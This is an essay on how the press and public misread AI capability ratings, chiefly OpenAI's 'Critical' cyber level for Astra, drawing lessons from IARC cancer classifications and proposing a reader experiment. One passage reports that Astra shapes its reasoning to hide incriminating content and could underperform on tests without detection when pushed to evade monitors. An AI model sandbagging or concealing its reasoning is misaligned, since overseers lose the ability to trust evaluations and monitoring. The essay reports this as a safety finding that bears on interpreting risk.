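When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, and in September that it was, several technology outlets correctly understood the level as describing a capability. SiliconANGLE's headline, *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026), included both the capability and the uncertainty about it. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) explained what a model must be able to do to reach the level.

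Elsewhere, headlines applied "critical" to the risk instead of the capability. The headline of Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) refers to a critical risk, while the article's first sentence refers to critical capabilities. *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, has the same mismatch between a headline about "Critical Cyber Risks" and the text below it. OpenAI hadn't rated any risk as critical, and in August nobody outside the company could use the model. A reader who sees only the headline gets the wrong word, though an editor might well think "risk" and "capability" interchangeable.

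By the time of the release, the level had become a "warning" in the headline of *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026), a story on the website of the Texas radio station WBAP. A warning normally calls for action, but the level doesn't require ordinary users to do anything.

Two outlets described the safeguards early in their coverage. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, opened by saying that only a limited group of testers would be able to use Astra's full power. The Japanese outlet ITmedia NEWS (2026) reported in its summary that Astra had reached the highest level, that the released version was restricted to defensive uses, and that OpenAI would gradually open the advanced functions to defenders. Readers of that summary learn the hazard and something about the exposure.

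A level can also work as an advertisement, because a company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls Astra OpenAI's "first Critical-rated cybersecurity model", which could pass for a mark of quality on a security product. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, alongside the model's achievements in mathematics and office work, although hacking ability is also a reason for strict safeguards.

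The level came with expensive delays and restrictions, which suggests it was more than marketing. Readers who dismiss it as hype could miss a real change in what attackers may soon be able to do.

Anthropic's levels are even harder to report. ASL-3 now refers only to safeguards, so a model doesn't "reach" it the way Astra reached Critical. A headline calling Claude Opus 4 a "Level 3 model" would present a precaution as a finding about the model, and probably as a finding that it is dangerous.

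### Models below the threshold

A model that hasn't reached High may still be able to do a lot of damage. OpenAI designed its levels around severe harm, and helping a gang steal $50 million from hospitals, for example, would fall far short of that. The levels also cover only a few domains, so parents can't use a rating in biology and cybersecurity to judge whether a chatbot gives their children good advice.

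A model can change in important ways that its capability level doesn't reflect. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in its summary that Astra's written reasoning had become much less useful for monitoring the model. OpenAI explains in its safety overview that Astra is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors.

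OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. The finding still matters for any future model that scores just below a threshold, because a low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model performed as well as it could. Readers who take "below High" to mean safe are assuming, without knowing it, that it did.

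### What might help

The easiest remedy is a new name, which IARC has already tried in the title of its monographs. Such a change may help people understand what kind of assessment they are reading but leave them just as worried, judging by an experiment by Freudenstein and colleagues. For AI, "Critical capability" would at least be harder to misread as "critical risk" than "Critical" alone. Numbered levels would avoid the everyday meaning of "critical", but readers would want to know how high the scale goes.

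When IARC put mobile phones in Group 2B, the group had 266 members. Understanding Uncertainty's *Spinning mobile phones* reports that the Sun and the Daily Express compared phones with petrol fumes and the insecticide DDT. The Times chose coffee, which was then in the same group, and ran a headline that put the cancer risk of phones "at coffee level". These comparisons were correct about the group, but none showed the size of the risk. The beverage industry later made the same kind of comparison with aloe vera.

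Better comparisons use amounts or rates, such as 9 to 14 cans a day or 1.9 extra cases per 100,000 people a year. Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi recommended adding such a baseline to the 40%, although their survey didn't test whether it would help. AI developers have few comparable numbers. They could compare a new model with an older one or with a human expert on the same task, but this describes what the model can do, not how often people will be harmed.

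A developer could state hazard and risk together more easily than IARC and JECFA did, because it assesses both itself. It could publish the model's capability level next to an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. But the developer also wants to sell the model, so readers have good reason to distrust a reassuring estimate unless an outside body makes it. The aspartame case also shows that people with an interest in one half of the statement will quote only that half.

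Describing the safeguards might also frighten people. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) reports that advice such as using a headset has unintentionally made people think phones are riskier. *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study with 3,902 students in nine countries, also concerns such effects. An AI company's security measures aren't advice to users, but a long list of them could have the same effect. Hiding them would be worse, since people need to know about them to judge the remaining danger.

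Admitting uncertainty can also lower confidence in experts. The 2021 experiments by Wiedemann and colleagues involved 344 German students. Some read that radiation from phones can cause headaches, and others read that it probably can. Those who read the hedged version had less confidence in the experts' competence. In another experiment, replacing a single figure of 2,400 leukaemia cases with a range of 100 to 2,400 had no measurable effect on confidence, fear or perceived risk.

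This could mean that readers forgive uncertainty more easily when it comes as a number, or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. It had only about 29 students for each version if each student took part in one experiment. A label such as "Critical, limited evidence" might therefore make the testers look less competent than "Critical" would. That would be a drawback, but any trust gained by hiding the doubt would be undeserved.

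The last remedy is to say plainly what a class doesn't mean. The statement has to be accurate, and the American food regulator went too far when it wrote that IARC's label for aspartame "does not mean that aspartame is actually linked to cancer" (FDA, 2023). IARC had found limited evidence of a link to a type of liver cancer. The FDA disagreed with that finding, but it presented its disagreement as an explanation of what the label means.

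OpenAI's overview explains in plain language what Critical means, including that Astra needs "the right tools and access". It gives no estimate of how likely an attack is with safeguards in place. It could add, "Critical describes what Astra could do without safeguards. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and a model without this rating isn't necessarily safe." The phone experiments suggest that sentences like these would correct some misunderstandings without changing how worried people feel.

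### An experiment for AI levels

Evidence about phones and cancer may not carry over to AI, so the levels are worth testing directly. Researchers could show 2,400 adults a short news story about an invented model and vary three facts at random: the level, the strength of the evidence, and whether the company filters the model or publishes its weights. That makes eight versions with 300 readers each. Each reader would estimate how sure the testers are, how much damage the model could do without safeguards if the testers are right, and how likely the released model is to cause a serious attack within a year.

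| Change in the story | Answer that should change | Sign of a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| High becomes Critical | Possible damage | Readers also think the testers are surer |
| Limited evidence becomes strong | How sure the testers are | Readers also think the model could do more damage |
| Filtered access becomes published weights | Likelihood of an attack | The estimate hardly changes |

Each row compares 1,200 readers with 1,200 others, enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The design tests whether people's estimates change when the facts change. This doesn't require a single correct answer, so it avoids the problem with the Innsbruck survey.

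Two more stories would test the third misreading. In one, skilled testers try for months to get dangerous help from a model and fail. In the other, hardly anyone has tested the model. Both models are rated below High, and readers who think they are equally safe have mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence of safety. Half of all the readers could also see the plain sentences, to test whether the sentences improve their answers.

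The researchers should recruit journalists and people who buy software for hospitals and banks, as well as the general public. A member of the public who misreads a level may only worry too much or too little, but a hospital that assumes "below High" means safe might connect the model to its patient records.
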